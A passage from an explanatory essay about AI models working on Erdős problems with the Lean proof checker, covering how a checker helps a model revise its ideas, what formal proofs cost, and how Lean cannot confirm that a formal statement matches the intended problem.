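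A checker can also help during a single attempt. In the *FrontierMath Erdős* runs, the models could use Lean while they worked, so they could find out that a favoured idea had failed and try another. The chess players in Bilalić and colleagues' experiment found the shorter mate once the familiar one no longer worked, and a rejected proof might similarly lead a model to look for another solution. Adamczewski and Bloom didn't run the problems without Lean, so nobody knows how much it contributed.

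Requiring a formal proof may have held the models back. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model could therefore find the right idea but reach its spending limit before it finished the formal proof.

Success on problems that a program can check may not carry over to other problems. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. No program can mark a wedding plan as correct, so RLVR can't train that skill directly, and a model that settles on the obvious plan gets no signal that a better one exists.

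Lean also can't check whether a formal statement captures the intended problem. People made that judgment for the 68 problems. Bloom reviewed the newly written Lean statements, and where Erdős's wording could be read in several ways, Bloom chose the reading that best captured the spirit of the problem.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe a case where this choice changes the answer. Another AI system worked on Erdős problem 741, which refers to "density" without specifying which kind. The system disproved the statement for one kind and proved it for another, and it remains open for a third. Lean can verify both results, but it can't determine which kind Erdős meant.

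The car wash question has the same difficulty. If someone formalized it as a choice of the cheapest way to travel 50 metres, a checker would accept a proof that walking is best. It would reject that answer only if the formal statement required the car to be at the car wash, and whoever wrote that requirement would already have noticed the hidden constraint.
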